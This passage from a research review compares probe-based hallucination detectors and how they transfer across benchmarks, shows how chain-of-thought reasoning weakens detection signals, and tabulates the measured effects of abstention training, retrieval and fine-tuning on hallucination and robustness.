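Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, compared 130 designs for such probes on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ReFact, which hides false details in longer texts. The best design reached an F1 of 0.82 on HaluEval (F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms). Average F1 was about 0.72 when training and test data came from the same benchmark, but about 0.44 on benchmarks not used for training. A detector that flags everything gets 0.67 if half the test items are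 false, so a probe that scores 0.44 may have no practical use. Training on a second benchmark sometimes reduced the drop, but not reliably.

Detectors do better when the test data are closer to the training data. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem. A probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench, and the reverse transfer was only slightly worse. Both sets consist of mathematics problems, so they differ mainly in difficulty.

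A detector's signal can also transfer to new data when its decision rule does not. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a probe trained on one reasoning dataset still separated answerable from unanswerable questions on another, with an AUROC of 0.93. But the complete system, which had to choose an answer or abstain, did no better on new data than a prompt with a well-tuned threshold. In one test a probe-based system scored 0.744 and the prompt 0.784. Much of the loss came from the decision rule, which suggests that operators should reset a detector's threshold whenever their users or topics change.

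Making the model itself more accurate can weaken a detector too. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, asked models to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice questions. They then checked how well the probability of the chosen answer separated right from wrong. These are the results for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters:

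| Test | Accuracy, no reasoning | With reasoning | AUROC, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 67% | 88% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59% | 72% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| MMLU | 55% | 77% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Reasoning removed many errors but made the model confident in most of those that remained. Some decline in detector performance might be expected in any case, since the errors that remain after careful reasoning are probably the more convincing ones. Performance declined less for detectors that compare several answers to the same question than for those that use internal signals or the model's stated confidence. More elaborate detectors also lost their usual advantage over simple ones.

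### Measured effects compared

The table lists the measured effects on each property. The studies use different models and totals, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable between rows.

| Intervention | Effect on hallucination or abstention | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding abstention (TruthRL, Llama, from memory) | Wrong answers on new question sets fell from 56% to 22% of questions | Accuracy gap to new sets almost unchanged; rewording not measured |
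| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Hallucination rate fell from 88% to 50% of questions not answered correctly | Not measured |
| Training for reasoning (2025 models) | Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average | Higher accuracy on altered puzzles, by indirect comparison |
| Fine-tuning on short factual answers (Llama, from memory) | Wrong answers rose from 53% to 75% of questions | GSM8K accuracy fell from 83% to 16% |
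| Retrieval, without abstention training | Wrong answers fell from 61% to 47% of questions for Qwen and rose from 53% to 54% for Llama | Some answers became less stable under paraphrase |
| Training for consistent answers (BERT) | Not measured | Answers to paraphrases became more consistent |
| Detectors that read internal signals | Average F1 of about 0.72 on the training benchmark | Detector's F1 fell to about 0.44 on other benchmarks; the model itself does not change |
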